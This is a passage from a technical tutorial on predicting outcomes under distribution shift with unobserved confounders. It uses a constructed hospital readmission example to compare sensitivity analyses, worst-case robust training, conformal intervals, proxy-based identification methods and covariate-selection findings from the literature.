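$R^2$ is the share of the full weights' variance that the recorded covariates leave unexplained, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $w^*-w$ and the outcome. The analyst can calculate the other two terms, which are 0.166 for readmission and 0.36 for the age weights.

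For B's rate to reach 35%, the forecast must be 9.8 points too low. Several combinations produce this error:

| $R^2$ | $\rho$ needed for a rate of 35% |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 |

The actual values are 0.79 and 0.30, which give the full error of 14.4 points.

Huang considers it an advantage that such parameters have fixed ranges, whereas $\Gamma$ can be arbitrarily large. Fixed ranges make the parameters easier to interpret but do not limit the error, because $R^2/(1-R^2)$ grows without bound as $R^2$ approaches 1. If both hospitals had the same age mix, every age weight would be one and $R^2$ would equal 1 for any size of shift in living arrangements, so the analyst would have to guess the variance of the full weights instead.

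Treatment effects need a third parameter, how much the effect varies between people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) uses the same three parameters to combine several trials. It notes that when effects vary a lot, even a small imbalance in $U$ can cause a large bias.

Hartman and Huang apply their method to polls from October 2020. Weighted by age, gender, race, education, party and religion, the polls showed Joe Biden ahead by 4.6 points in Michigan and behind by 0.4 points in North Carolina. Omitting a variable would have to cause an error of 4.6 points to reverse the Michigan result, but only 0.4 points to reverse the North Carolina one. Neither lead was statistically distinguishable from zero, so sampling error could also have reversed them. In the election,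 Biden won Michigan by 2.8 points and lost North Carolina by about 1.4.

They also consider variables recorded in the source but not in the target, such as political interest, which a poll can ask about but no census measures. If A recorded living arrangements and B did not, the analyst would need to guess only the share of B's patients who live alone. If this share is the same in both age groups, B's rate is 18% plus 0.36 points for each percentage point of the share, so it reaches 35% when 47% of patients live alone. A local doctor could judge that share far more easily than a value of $\Gamma$ or $R^2$.

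### Choosing the limit from recorded covariates

Analysts often choose the limit by leaving out a measured covariate, recalculating the weights and seeing how much changes. They then ask whether the unmeasured variable could matter more than that covariate.

Age is the only recorded variable, and leaving it out would change the forecast for B from 25.2% to 21%. The first figure is 1.2 times the second, so a variable as important as age corresponds to $\Gamma = 1.2$. The resulting range, 21.0% to 30.2%, misses B's actual rate by more than 9 points. In the two-parameter form, a variable that matches age in the variance it adds to the weights and in its correlation with readmission has $R^2 = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.17$. It would cause an error of 4.2 points, less than a third of the actual error.

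*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) uses this approach in a study of whether eating fish raises blood mercury levels. The effect would lose statistical significance if an omitted variable explained 57% of the variation in the true weights. The corresponding figure for leaving out race, the strongest recorded covariate, is 19%, compared with 17% for education and 14% for income. An omitted variable would therefore have to explain about three times as much of the variation as race to make the effect lose significance.

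This is reassuring only if no unrecorded variable is that much stronger than race, which the comparison cannot establish. In the hospital example, age was recorded because every hospital records it, but living alone mattered far more to the difference between A and B. The benchmark is more convincing when researchers have deliberately collected the covariates they expect to matter most.

Leaving out recorded covariates one at a time can also understate their importance. Suppose A also recorded whether patients had retired. Leaving out either age or retirement would hardly change the weights, because the other would stand in for it, so both would look unimportant. Leaving out related covariates together avoids this problem, but several unrecorded variables could still act in the same direction.

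Another benchmark is Hospital C, whose outcomes are known. There, 40% of patients live alone, and readmission rates are 1.29 times A's at each age. Using that ratio for B gives a range of 19.6% to 32.4%, which is still too low because B differs from A more than C does.

### Training a model for the worst case

In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) build the limit $\Gamma$ into model training. They treat the source as a selected part of the target and limit how far a case's chance of selection can depend on its outcome, given its covariates. This amounts to the limit on $q(y|x)/p(y|x)$ above.

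Their method looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss among all targets within the limit. At each $x$, the worst target makes the outcomes with the highest losses $\Gamma$ times as common and all others $1/\Gamma$ times as common. For a continuous outcome, the first group must contain a share $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the source cases at that $x$, which is a third when $\Gamma = 2$. The analyst does not have to identify these cases in advance. Instead, the method trains the model $f$ together with a second function $a$ to minimise the source average of

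$$
\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell \;+\; \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Bigr)a(x) \;+\; \Bigl(\Gamma-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Bigr)\max\{\ell-a(x),\,0\},
$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of $f$ on each case. At the minimum, $a(x)$ is the threshold that separates the high losses from the rest.

Sahoo and colleagues prove that a fully flexible model trained in this way has the lowest worst-case loss for any mix of covariates in the target, as long as both populations cover the same covariate values. Importance weights are therefore needed only when the model is restricted, for example to linear functions.

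For the hospital model with squared error and $\Gamma = 1.6$, the worst-case calculation raises the predicted risks from 14% and 28% to 22.4% and 44.8%. The robust model's expected error at B then cannot exceed 0.233 if the limit holds, compared with 0.257 for the ordinary model. The table compares their actual errors:

| Where the model is used | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.161 | 0.179 |
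| Hospital B, if 60% live alone | 0.253 | 0.231 |
| Hospital B, if nobody lives alone | 0.151 | 0.198 |

The robust model does well when 60% of patients live alone because its predictions happen to be close to the true risks of 22% and 44%. Squared error is largest when risks are near 50%, so the worst case here is always a higher readmission rate. If nobody at B lives alone, the shift is still within the limit, but the method moves the predictions in the wrong direction.

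Sahoo and colleagues tested their method on two American health surveys from 2021. They trained models to predict a score for anxiety and depression, using 400,000 responses to the Household Pulse Survey, the online survey that overestimated vaccination. They then tested the models on 424,000 responses to a telephone survey with a much higher response rate (44%, compared with 2–10%). The telephone survey had not measured the same score, so they estimated it from a related question, which makes the test less direct. As $\Gamma$ increased, error on the online survey rose, while error on the telephone survey fell at first and then rose when $\Gamma$ became too large.

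The second test was to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care, using training data resampled to over-represent some lengths of stay. Larger values of $\Gamma$ again reduced the target error and increased the training error. A method that limited the joint shift in $X$ and $Y$ reduced the target error only modestly.

A simple example shows the weakness of joint limits. In one group, outcomes are 4 or −4, and in another they are 10 or −10, with the positive value twice as common in both. An analyst who suspects that the source over-represents positive outcomes should move both predictions towards zero, as the conditional method does. The joint method assumes that the target contains more of the second group, where errors are larger, and lowers only that group's prediction, sometimes to below the first group's. Adjusting for a change in group sizes is unnecessary here because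 the model already takes each case's group as an input.

### Prediction intervals with an allowance for conditional shift

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only under covariate shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) keeps its importance weights and adds an allowance for a conditional shift, assuming that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q(y|x)$ from $p(y|x)$ is at most $\rho_{\mathrm{KL}}$ at every $x$. This bound applies to an average over outcomes, so a rare outcome can still become many times more common, which a small $\Gamma$ would rule out.

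To guarantee coverage of $1-\alpha$ in the target, the method aims for a higher coverage $\beta$ in the reweighted source, where

$$
(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} + \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} = \rho_{\mathrm{KL}} .
$$

For 90% coverage and $\rho_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.01$, $\beta$ is 93.7%. Coverage could fall from 93.7% to below 90% only if the outcome distribution shifted by more than the limit. Using 93.7% instead of 90% widens the intervals, even if no conditional shift has occurred.

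The guarantee is exact if the analyst knows the weights. Estimated weights can reduce coverage in proportion to their average error. A doubly robust version replaces that average error with the product of the errors in the weights and in an outcome model, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. Neither version guarantees coverage if the real conditional shift exceeds $\rho_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

Treating the covariate shift and the conditional shift separately keeps the allowance small. The age difference between A and B amounts to a divergence of 0.193, so a method with a single limit on the shift in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ would need a limit of 0.203 to allow for the same conditional shift of 0.01. It would then have to aim for 99.5% coverage instead of 93.7%.

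Ai and Ren's experiments show the same effect. In simulations with 50 covariates and a true divergence of 0.01, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target, and the joint method often returned infinitely long intervals. Ai and Ren's method came very close to 90% when they set $\rho_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to its true value. They also used census data from New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than \$50,000, with a coverage target of 80%. Weighting improved coverage but left it below 80%, while their method reached roughly 80% for a wide range of limits.

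$\rho_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is hard to choose by intuition. At Hospital B, where readmission is 57% more common than at A in each age group, the divergence is only 0.058 for older patients and 0.023 for younger ones. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit from a few labelled target cases. If there are none, they suggest reporting intervals for several values and letting the user decide how much extra width to accept for more protection.

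### Scaling the interval by the observed shift

Jin and colleagues use the covariate shift, which the analyst can measure, to predict the size of the conditional shift. As described earlier, the standardised conditional shift was usually the smaller of the two in their replication data. Their interval for the target's result is

$$
\bigl[\;\hat\theta_w - \hat t_X\,\hat s\;,\;\; \hat\theta_w + \hat t_X\,\hat s\;\bigr], \qquad
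\hat t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{(\bar x_Q^{(k)}-\bar x_P^{(k)})^2}{\hat\sigma_k^2}} .
$$

Here $\hat\theta_w$ is the covariate-adjusted estimate, and $\hat s$ is the standard deviation, in the source, of what the covariates leave unexplained. The quantity $\hat t_X$ measures the shift in the $L$ covariates, using their averages in each population and their variances $\hat\sigma_k^2$ in the source.

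For the hospitals, $\hat t_X$ is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and $\hat s$ is 40.1 points, so the interval extends 24.1 points on either side of 25.2%, from 1.1% to 49.3%. It contains B's actual rate but is about twice as wide as the range for $\Gamma = 1.6$. Its advantage is that it doesn't require the analyst to choose $\Gamma$.

Jin and colleagues justify the method with a model of random shifts. Imagine dividing the source population into many small groups by $X$ and $U$, each equally common. Chance then makes each group somewhat more or less common in the target, independently of the others. Such shifts do not favour recorded variables over unrecorded ones, so the movement in $X$ indicates how much $U$ has probably moved. In large samples, the squared standardised shifts have typical sizes

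$$
\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_P}+\frac{1}{n_Q}+\delta^2}_{\text{each covariate}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_P}+\frac{1}{n_Q}+\delta^2 r}_{\text{conditional shift}},
$$

where $\delta$ is the strength of the random changes. The factor $r$ is at most 1. It compares the variation due to $X$ and $U$ with the total variation in the quantity whose conditional shift we are measuring.

In a randomized experiment, $r$ can be well below 1 because much of the variation comes from the random assignment of treatment, which works the same way at every site. A readmission rate involves no such assignment. If $X$ and $U$ together determine who returns, $r$ equals 1, and under the model there is no reason to expect the conditional shift to be smaller than the measured covariate shift. With many uncorrelated covariates, it would be larger about a third of the time. The interval is therefore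 better suited to treatment effects than to a forecast like B's.

In both replication projects, the intervals had the intended 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals did too, but they were much wider, even with a data-based limit on the conditional shift. Worst-case methods assume that the whole shift moves the result in one direction, whereas many small random changes partly cancel out. When Jin and colleagues instead used other hypotheses tested at the same sites to set the multiple of $\hat t_X\,\hat s$, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as narrow as if the researchers had known the true relation between the two shifts.

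They warn against using the method when the recruitment strategy changes, for example when one study recruits university students and the next only middle-aged people. The difference in age is deliberate, so it is weak evidence of how much other variables have changed. The interval could be much too wide if little else has changed, or much too narrow, as in the earlier example where B has A's age mix but 60% of its patients live alone. Apart from sampling error, the interval there would shrink to the single value 21%, while B's actual rate is 33%.

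## Can proxies or further measurements recover the answer?

Even if neither hospital records who lives alone, both may keep other records that depend on whether a patient does. Suppose their admission forms ask for an emergency contact. At both hospitals and at every age, 90% of patients who live alone leave the field blank, compared with 20% of other patients. Whether the field is blank is then a proxy ($W$), a recorded variable that carries information about $U$.

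At Hospital B, the field is blank for 62% of patients in each age group. If a share $s$ of them live alone, then $0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.62$, so

$$
s = \frac{0.62 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 60\%.
$$

The analyst can also work out how much living alone raises the risk of readmission. At Hospital A, 34% of the contact fields are blank, so 20% of patients live alone. By Bayes' rule, 53% of A's patients with a blank field live alone, compared with 3% of those who named a contact. The readmission rates of older patients in these two groups are 41.2% and 21.2%. Both rates are possible only if the risk is 60% for older patients who live alone and 20% for those who live with others. The same calculation gives risks of 30% and 10% for younger patients. The forecast for B is then 39.6%, which is correct.

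### What the latent shift assumption adds

This calculation relies on a form of latent shift, the assumption that only the distribution of $U$ changes and everything given $U$ stays the same:

$$
q(u) \ne p(u), \qquad q(x,w,y|u) = p(x,w,y|u).
$$

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that latent shift generalises two older assumptions. It reduces to covariate shift if $U$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, and to label shift if $U$ affects $X$ only through $Y$.

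Without such an assumption, B's readmission rate at each age could be anything. Under latent shift, the analyst only needs to find out how common each value of $U$ is at B. If $U$ is whether a patient lives alone, this is a single number, the share of B's patients who live alone, and one equation from the proxy is enough to determine it.

The two hospitals do not strictly satisfy the assumption. At hospital A, half of the patients who live alone are 65 or over, compared with 80% at B, so the distribution of age given $U$ has changed too. The calculation still works because it treats each age group separately, and within an age group only the share living alone differs between the hospitals.

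The assumption applies to the proxy as well as the outcome. Suppose clerks at B skip the contact question for half of all patients, regardless of their living arrangements. The field is then blank for 81% of patients, which raises the estimated share living alone to 87% and the forecast to 49.4%, almost 10 percentage points too high. The analyst would notice a problem only if the share of blank fields fell outside the possible range of 20% to 90%.

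### Why the proxy cannot simply join the covariates

A simpler idea is to treat the blank field as another covariate and weight A's patients by age and $W$ together. This gives a forecast of only 30.2%, because a blank field has a different meaning at each hospital:

| Emergency contact | Share living alone at A | Share living alone at B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 53% | 87% |
| Named | 3% | 16% |

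The problem is the same as with weighting by age alone. Among patients with a blank field, the share living alone after weighting is still 53%, the same as at A. Adding $W$ removes 35% of the remaining 14.4-point error. In this example, that percentage equals the squared correlation between $W$ and living alone at A.

In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) found the same weakness in text classification. They predicted where Twitter users lived from their tweets, with gender as the confounder. When the link between gender and location weakened in the test data, adjusting for the true gender raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85. Adding errors to the gender labels reduced this gain and made the classifier less robust. With 20% of the labels wrong, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.028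 to 0.062.

### Where the 90% and 20% come from

The calculation for B used the rates at which patients with different living arrangements leave the field blank. If nobody records living arrangements, nobody knows these rates either, and A's records of age, blank fields and readmissions do not determine them. All three rows below fit those records exactly, as well as B's ages and blank fields:

| Blank if alone | Blank if with others | Share alone at A | Share alone at B | Forecast for B |
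|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 34% | 62% | 30.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 39.6% |
| 90% | 25% | 14% | 57% | 47.6% |

Using $W$ as a covariate amounts to choosing the top row, where the blank field identifies exactly who lives alone. The other rows show that changing one rate by 5 points moves the forecast by 8 points.

The most direct remedy is to ask some of A's patients whether they live alone. Among 200 patients, about 40 would live alone, so the survey would estimate the 90% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points and the 20% with a standard error of about 3.

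Landeiro and Culotta similarly train a classifier for gender on a second dataset that records it, and measure its errors there. They use these errors to estimate the true correlation between gender and location in the main dataset, then change some of the predicted genders to match it. They report better accuracy and robustness, in some settings close to the results with gender fully recorded. The method depends on the classifier having similar error rates in both datasets.

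### Concepts and a second source of information about U

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that we can sometimes recover the missing rates from the source data even if nobody recorded $U$. Besides a proxy, they need a concept variable, which carries the whole effect of $X$ on $Y$ among cases with the same $U$. Their example is a doctor's summary of an infection, which stands between the raw measurements in a patient's record and the diagnosis. If we hold the concept fixed, any remaining relation between $X$ and $Y$ must come from $U$, so $X$ acts as a second proxy.

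In the hospital example, age group can serve as the concept. Suppose A also records meal deliveries, which 70% of patients living alone and 10% of the others receive. Deliveries do not affect readmission, and once we know whether a patient lives alone they are unrelated to blank fields. The analyst knows none of these percentages. For A's older patients, we can arrange the observed frequencies in two matrices:

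$$
M_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & p(\text{blank}) \\ p(\text{meals}) & p(\text{meals, blank}) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.34 \\ 0.22 & 0.142 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.14 \\ 0.10 & 0.0788 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

$M_1$ contains the same frequencies as $M_0$, but counts only patients who were readmitted. Each entry of $M_0$ is a sum of two terms, one for patients living alone and one for the rest. In $M_1$, the same two terms appear multiplied by each group's readmission risk. The product

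$$
M_0^{-1}M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.086 & -0.103 \\ 0.571 & 0.714 \end{pmatrix}
$$

therefore has those risks as its eigenvalues, 0.6 and 0.2. Its left eigenvectors, scaled to start with 1, are $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1, 0.2)$, which contain the missing rates for the blank field. The calculation does not tell us which group lives alone, but the forecast doesn't depend on the names of the groups.

Once the analyst has these figures, B does not even need to record emergency contacts. If 46% of its patients in each age group receive meal deliveries, then $(0.46-0.10)/0.60 = 60\%$ of them live alone. For an individual prediction, the analyst reweights the groups within the source's model:

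$$
q(y|x) \;\propto\; \sum_u p(y|x,u)\,p(u|x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)} .
$$

The same source model works for any further target, because only the ratio $q(u)/p(u)$ changes.

The method needs $X$, $Y$, the concept and the proxy in the source, but only $X$ in the target. When the variables are discrete, $U$ must have no more categories than $X$ or $W$, and every value of $U$ in the target must also occur in the source. The outcome must depend on $U$ at each value of the concept, or the eigenvalues coincide and the groups cannot be separated. This calculation becomes impractical for continuous data, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead fit a latent variable model, which estimates the hidden groups along with the other relationships. They report that their approach did better than adjusting for covariate shift or label shift.

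### Bridge functions

Tsai and colleagues avoid estimating anything about $U$ directly. They look for a bridge function $h(w,x)$ whose average over the proxy gives the right average outcome in every population:

$$
E_r[Y|x] = \sum_w h(w,x)\,p_r(w|x) \qquad \text{for each source population } r .
$$

With two possible values of $W$, there are two unknowns at each age, so two source hospitals are enough. Hospital C, where 40% of patients live alone, can be the second:

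| Patients aged 65 or over | Contact left blank | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 34% | 28% |
| Hospital C | 48% | 36% |
| Hospital B | 62% | 44% (forecast) |

Between A and C, a 14-point increase in blank fields goes with an 8-point increase in readmissions. B has another 14 points of blank fields, so its forecast is another 8 points higher. The same calculation gives 22% for younger patients and 39.6% overall. The analyst doesn't need to know the 90%, the 20% or the share living alone.

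The bridge function here is $h = 65.7\%$ for a blank field and 8.6% for a named contact. An ordinary regression on $W$ would instead give the readmission rates of A's older patients with and without a blank field, which are 41.2% and 21.2%. These rates are closer together because $W$ is a noisy measure of whether a patient lives alone, and the noise hides much of the effect of living alone. The bridge function corrects for the noise because it has to reproduce the averages of whole populations.

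The correction makes the forecast less precise. With 500 older patients at each source hospital, the forecast for B's older patients has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2 points for the uncorrected figure of 28%. Small errors at A and C grow in the forecast because B lies outside the range between them.

With several source populations, the analyst needs $X$, $W$ and $Y$ in each source and $X$ and $W$ in the target. If $U$ has $k$ categories, the analyst needs at least $k$ sources with sufficiently different mixes of $U$, and $W$ must have at least $k$ categories. For a continuous $U$, Tsai and colleagues show that no finite number of sources guarantees the right answer, but they expect the error to shrink as sources are added if the relationships are smooth enough.

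A concept variable can replace the extra populations. The analyst then compares groups within one source that have the same concept but different $X$. $U$ may be continuous. For example, A's older patients with meal deliveries have more blank fields and more readmissions than those without, and comparing these two groups gives the same bridge function as comparing A and C. This version requires the proxy and the concept in both source and target. It also assumes completeness, which roughly means that $X$ varies enough with $U$ for any difference in $U$ to show up in the observed averages.

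For continuous variables, Tsai and colleagues estimate the bridge in two stages of kernel regression. The first stage predicts the distribution of the proxy from $X$, and the second finds the function of the proxy whose predicted average fits the outcomes. For a new target, the analyst repeats only the first stage. In their experiments, this method did better than methods that try to recover $U$, and it worked with two source populations even when $U$ was continuous.

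### A mixture of experts

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2024) requires only a proxy or unlabelled data from other populations in addition to the labelled source data. The paper notes that a single proxy does not identify $U$ in general, as the table of three forecasts illustrated. It therefore assumes that for every value of $U$, some cases have covariates that make that value nearly certain.

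Suppose the notes for some of A's patients say "lives alone" and for others "wife at home". In the first set, 90% of patients have a blank field, compared with 20% in the second. The analyst can take the missing rates from these clear cases and apply them to everyone else. Prashant and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated group probabilities is at most of the order of $(1-\eta)/(2\eta-1)$, where $\eta$ is the certainty available for the least recognisable group. This bound falls to zero as $\eta$ approaches 1. They argue that rich covariates make high certainty more likely, provided each new covariate adds information about $U$.

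A neural network, guided by the proxy, estimates each case's probability of belonging to each group. The predictor, a mixture of experts, makes a separate prediction for each group and averages the predictions, weighted by those probabilities. In the target data, the method estimates the new group sizes from $X$ alone and adjusts the probabilities to match. It assumes that the distribution of $X$ within each group stays the same.

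Prashant and colleagues tested the method on US census data, hiding one variable and changing its distribution. In the three tasks with a proxy, the smaller group grew from 5% of the training data to 95% of the test data. In the two with several sources, the researchers trained mainly on Californians and tested mainly on Puerto Ricans. The table gives accuracy in the target:

| Task | Hidden variable | Extra information | Ordinary training | Best rival | Mixture of experts |
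|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Real proxies | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age | Synthetic proxy | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | Synthetic proxy | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Moving house | State | Several sources | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |

The employment task is the most realistic test of a proxy, because public insurance and independent living are real census records that carry information about disability. The method beat ordinary training by 3.9 points but the best competing method by only 0.7, though the competing method was given the true disability status during training. The largest gain, on commuting, came with a proxy that the researchers generated themselves.

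The results are weak evidence about whether this method is better than that of Tsai and colleagues. Their method needs both a proxy and several populations, and the researchers gave it random noise in place of whichever was missing.

### Weak and imperfect proxies

A proxy is useless if it is equally common with and without $U$. If 30% of all patients left the field blank regardless of living arrangements, B's figure would be 30% no matter what share of its patients lived alone, and the equation for $s$ would become $0/0$.

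A proxy only weakly related to the unobserved variable still gives an answer, but a very noisy one. With 1,000 patients at B and the original rates of 90% and 20%, the estimated share living alone has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the rates were 35% and 30%, the standard error would be about 30 points. Each point in the share moves the forecast by 0.36 points, so the forecast's standard error would rise from 0.8 to nearly 11 points, even if the analyst knew both rates and all the risks exactly.

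A proxy may also be unable to distinguish some values of $U$. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) groups together all values of $U$ that give the proxy the same distribution. It proves that the target's average outcome at each $x$ is still identified if the source populations contain these groups in sufficiently different proportions. The number of sources then has to match the number of groups, which can be much smaller than the number of values of $U$.

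This works only if the proxy can distinguish the differences in $U$ that matter for the outcome. Suppose some patients who live alone have a daily carer, and the field is blank equally often whether or not they have one. If the carer makes no difference to readmission, the analyst can ignore it. But suppose older patients living alone have a risk of 40% with a carer and 80% without. At A and C, half of them have a carer, so their average risk is 60%, as before. If nobody at B has a carer, the actual rate for its older patients is 56%, but the forecast is still 44%.

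The data from A and C would not reveal this, because a line fits any two points. Another labelled hospital off the line would be a warning, but one on it would be reassuring only if its patients had a different mix of carers. Rahiminasab and colleagues also suggest checking whether better proxies or more varied sources improve predictions in the target. If these add information about $U$ but predictions do not improve, the proxy may be missing the differences that matter.

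Their method also chooses which cases to collect proxies for, since a proxy may be an expert's costly judgement. In tests on five datasets, it usually had the lowest error when the shift was large. On US census records with a constructed outcome, its squared error under the largest shift was 0.132, compared with 0.150 for Tsai and colleagues' method and 0.158 for a model trained on a few target labels. Under the smallest shift, simpler methods did better on three of the five datasets. The researchers generated every proxy, and their method also used a few target labels, so these results do not show how well imperfect proxies work without labels.

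### Recording the missing variable

If the hospitals can ask patients whether they live alone, the analyst can add the answers to the covariates and avoid the assumptions that a proxy requires. Knowing what to ask is harder. With labelled samples from both populations, the analyst can use the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues, described earlier, to search for the groups whose outcomes differ most. At B, the gap is larger for older patients, at 16 points, so it makes sense to interview them first.

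The analyst can then compare candidate variables with the earlier error formula, effect times imbalance. In this constructed list, all figures are for older patients:

| Candidate | Effect on risk (points) | Share at A | Share at B | Error it could explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 40 | 20% | 60% | 16.0 |
| Takes five or more medicines | 15 | 50% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Lives over 30 km from the hospital | 2 | 5% | 70% | 1.3 |

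The number of medicines has a larger effect than distance in A, so an analyst who looked only at A might choose it. An analyst who looked only for differences between the hospitals would choose distance instead. Neither variable comes close to explaining the gap. Related candidates may explain some of the same error, so their contributions do not simply add up.

Small samples are enough for this comparison. Interviews with 200 of A's older patients would give an estimate of the 40-point effect with a standard error of about 8 points. Interviews on the day of admission can provide the share of B's patients who live alone, so there is no need to wait for readmissions.

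If A recorded living arrangements for all 1,000 of its patients and B asked 200 of its own, the forecast would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Estimating the readmission rate from a random sample of 200 outcomes at B would give a standard error of 3.5 points. The interviews are slightly more precise and quicker, but they correct the forecast only if living alone is the only important difference between A and B. Sampling outcomes doesn't rely on that assumption.

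### Should a model use every available covariate?

An analyst who cannot identify the missing variable might consider adding every recorded variable to the model. One view is that models should instead use only causes of the outcome, because causal relationships are more likely to stay the same in new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this view on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used existing research and expert advice to sort the covariates by their causal relationship to the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes, obesity and diet as arguable causes, and high blood pressure as an effect.

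In all 16 tasks, models using every covariate were more accurate than models using only causes of the outcome, in both the source and the target. Their accuracy also fell no more from source to target than that of the causes-only models. Even adding effects of the outcome to its causes improved accuracy in the target. Special causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causes.

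Nastl and Hardt do not think this contradicts the theory. A model of the true causal mechanism has the smallest worst-case error when the covariates can change by any amount, but only if the data include all the direct causes of the outcome. They conclude that real tabular data are unlikely to meet such assumptions. They also acknowledge that their causal labels are approximate, and in the two intensive-care tasks they were confident about only five of 7,491 covariates.

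Reddy and colleagues attribute the finding to hidden confounders. Covariates that do not cause the outcome can still carry information about an unobserved cause. For example, the blank field does not cause readmission, but adding it to age brought the forecast for B closer to the actual rate. In the simulation described earlier, a regression on $X$ alone got the direction of the relationship wrong. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each population corrected the direction, and adding a covariate related to $U$ improved the predictions further.

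*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) offers a less general explanation. It examines the three datasets in which using all covariates had helped most. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth in the income data, had some of the least stable relations to the outcome. Many of the other covariates had stable relations to it, so it is unsurprising that they helped. Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some covariates, or hidden confounders may have made the relations unstable.

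Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case with the opposite result. The outcome depended on one causal covariate and several non-causal ones, whose effect changed sign in the target. The model with all the covariates then did worse than the model with only the causal one, though it did better when the sign stayed the same.

Any particular addition may therefore not help, because the 16 tasks compare whole sets of covariates, and a harmful one could go unnoticed among many useful ones. Suppose 20% of B's patients live alone, as at A, and B's form has no field for an emergency contact. An analyst who codes every contact at B as blank and adds this variable to age gets a forecast of 37.1%, whereas age alone would have given the correct 25.2%. Adding a collider, such as the nurse's visit in the earlier example, can cause a similar error. Before adding a covariate, the analyst should check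 that it has the same meaning and recording rules in both populations.

### Choosing between the routes

All the methods below assume that patients with the same $X$ and $U$ have the same risk in every population, and that every value of $U$ in the target also occurs in the source. Methods that use a proxy also assume that it depends on $U$ in the same way in every population and is related to the outcome only through $U$.

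| Route | Data from the source | Data from the target | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with measured error rates | $X$, $W$, $Y$, and $U$ for a sample | $X$, $W$ | The sample's error rates apply to everyone |
| Concept, proxy and eigendecomposition | $X$, $W$, $Y$, concept | $X$ | $U$ has few categories; $X$ given $U$ is stable |
| Bridge function with a concept | $X$, $W$, $Y$, concept | $X$, $W$, concept | The concept carries the whole effect of $X$ given $U$; completeness |
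| Bridge function with several sources | $X$, $W$, $Y$ from each | $X$, $W$ | $U$ has few categories; the sources differ enough |
| Mixture of experts with a proxy | $X$, $W$, $Y$ | $X$ | Some cases clearly belong to each group; $X$ given $U$ is stable |
| Recording $U$ | $X$, $U$, $Y$ | $X$, $U$ | No other important variable is missing |

If the analyst can still ask patients, recording $U$ is usually the best choice, because it needs the fewest assumptions and lets the analyst see whether $U$ explains the gap. Proxies are more useful for old records, when asking is no longer possible. In that case, even a small survey linking the proxy to $U$ is very useful, because the alternatives rely on assumptions that are much harder to check, about concepts, clear cases or the variety of the sources.
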